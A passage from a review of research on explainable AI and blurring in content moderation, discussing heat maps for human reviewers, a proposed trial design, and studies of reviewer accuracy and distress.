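No published trial seems to have tested highlighted regions with professional image moderators. Calabrese and colleagues wanted to compare explanations on the same posts, but they lacked a suitable dataset of pictures with marked explanations, so they used text. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* predicts that its marked clips will shorten reviews, since the average video lasts 106 seconds, but explicitly doesn't claim to have measured any time saved.

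*How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heat maps on other image tasks. Some found benefits, but no effect or worse performance was also quite common. Benefits were rarer when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. Deciding whether an image breaks a rule is a task about the image, so heat maps may help reviewers less than they help developers who are checking whether the AI relies on a shortcut feature.

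*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) combined studies of classification tasks and found that people did better with explainable AI support. This average improvement could come from the AI's advice as much as from its explanations, and it could hide the imbalance in the queue example.

To settle the question for moderation, a trial would use professional reviewers and pictures that a real classifier had flagged. Experts would first decide, without seeing highlights, which flags were wrong. Each reviewer would then judge different pictures in each of several settings, in rotating order, as in the Snapchat study. One setting would show only the picture and the category, another would add the classifier's heat map, and a third would instead add a map with the highlight moved to another plausible object. If reviewers did just as well with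 the moved highlight, any benefit from the heat map could not come from its information about the classifier.

The trial should include different kinds of wrong flags and report results for each kind separately. Heat maps are most likely to help reviewers with flags caused by something irrelevant, such as red sauce, and unlikely to help with toy guns or with flags that depend on the style of the whole picture. If the trial reported only an average across all kinds, it could miss a real benefit for the first.

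Wrong flags should also be about as rare as they are in practice. If half of the flags were wrong, as in the tweet experiment, reviewers would soon learn to be suspicious. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% in the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn would take about 1,500 decisions on wrong flags in each setting, assuming independent decisions and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If only one flag in ten is wrong, the trial needs about 15,000 flags per setting. The Snapchat moderators judged 20,000 posts per setting, so a trial of this size is practical.

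A display that shows evidence against the flag may also be worth testing. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI assistants that helped 300 people choose the legal category for an illegal post, while another 150 people worked unaided. One assistant suggested a single category and gave a reason, and the other listed arguments for and against several categories. When the AI's advice was wrong, people chose correctly 46% of the time with the single suggestion and 74% with the arguments. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, which did not differ significantly. People took longer with the arguments, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

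For the cook's photograph, such a display could mark the sauce and the knife as evidence for violence, and the tomatoes and the tipped pan as evidence against it. Heat maps that drop negative values, such as Grad-CAM's, can't show the evidence against it. The experiment used text posts and ordinary users, so the size of the benefit may differ for reviewers checking images. Choosing a better category also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI had suggested an overly broad category, 92% of those who saw the arguments still chose a severe penalty, compared with 81% of those who saw a single suggestion, though the difference wasn't significant.

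### Blurring to protect reviewers

Locating harmful content could also spare reviewers from looking at it, whether or not that content caused the flag. Bethany and colleagues obscured counterfactual regions for this purpose, but they measured the effect on classifiers, not on people.

Studies with people have mostly blurred the whole picture. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had crowd workers sort pictures into sexual, graphic and safe under six conditions. A medium blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and a strong one by 26.9. Three other groups started with the strong blur but could reduce it with a slider, or reveal small areas by clicking or hovering. Their accuracy and speed did not differ significantly from those of workers who saw unblurred pictures.

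Hovering reduced expected exhaustion the most. Of the workers who saw ordinary pictures, 40% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by this work, compared with 18% of those who hovered. Clicking seemed to increase expected exhaustion, at 51%, perhaps because it took so much effort. However, each worker saw only nine pictures and had to imagine doing the job all day. The designs did not significantly change how comfortable workers felt or their overall balance of good and bad feelings during the task.

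Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, found that neither a fixed blur nor greyscale protected people from distress. They randomly assigned 309 people to ordinary, blurred or greyscale pictures in a simulated moderation task. Anxiety and mood worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and the groups had similar numbers of unwanted memories of the pictures afterwards. In a second study, 365 people chose their own format. Many of those who chose blur or greyscale said it had softened the impact, but their anxiety and mood were no better than those of people who saw the ordinary pictures. Those who chose blur or greyscale also rated their unwanted memories as more distressing, perhaps because people more sensitive to such pictures are more likely to choose a blur.

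Neither study let people adjust each picture, so these results don't contradict the benefit of hovering. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from control over individual pictures. But they also describe a 2019 trial with professional moderators in which greyscale improved positive mood and blurring lowered it. Das and colleagues report that the moderators found the blur frustrating, even though they could hover over a picture to see the original. The results may differ because hovering revealed the whole picture in that trial but only a small area in the later one.

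Marking words can also make text moderation less unpleasant. In the tweet experiment, discomfort, measured on a scale from 6 to 30, rose by 1.7 points for people who saw the important words marked and by 3.4 points for those who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the markings let people look at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. That could reduce distress, but it could also make people miss context that shows a tweet to be harmless. *HateBuffer* (Park and colleagues, 2025) changed the comments themselves. One group of participants saw comments that hid who the target was, and another saw milder versions of the offensive phrases. A third group saw both changes but could reveal the original words, much as hovering reveals part of a blurred picture.

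Blurring is a particular problem when the flag is wrong. In the cook's photograph, a tool would probably blur the red stain, which is what the reviewer has to identify. Lewitzka and colleagues found that people put a lot of effort into imagining blurred details, and warn that someone may mistake a spilled liquid for blood in greyscale. A blur that lifts when the mouse is over it would let the reviewer check the stain. But Das and colleagues used clear examples of safe and unsafe pictures, so their experiment doesn't show how often people would look closely enough to recognise the sauce.
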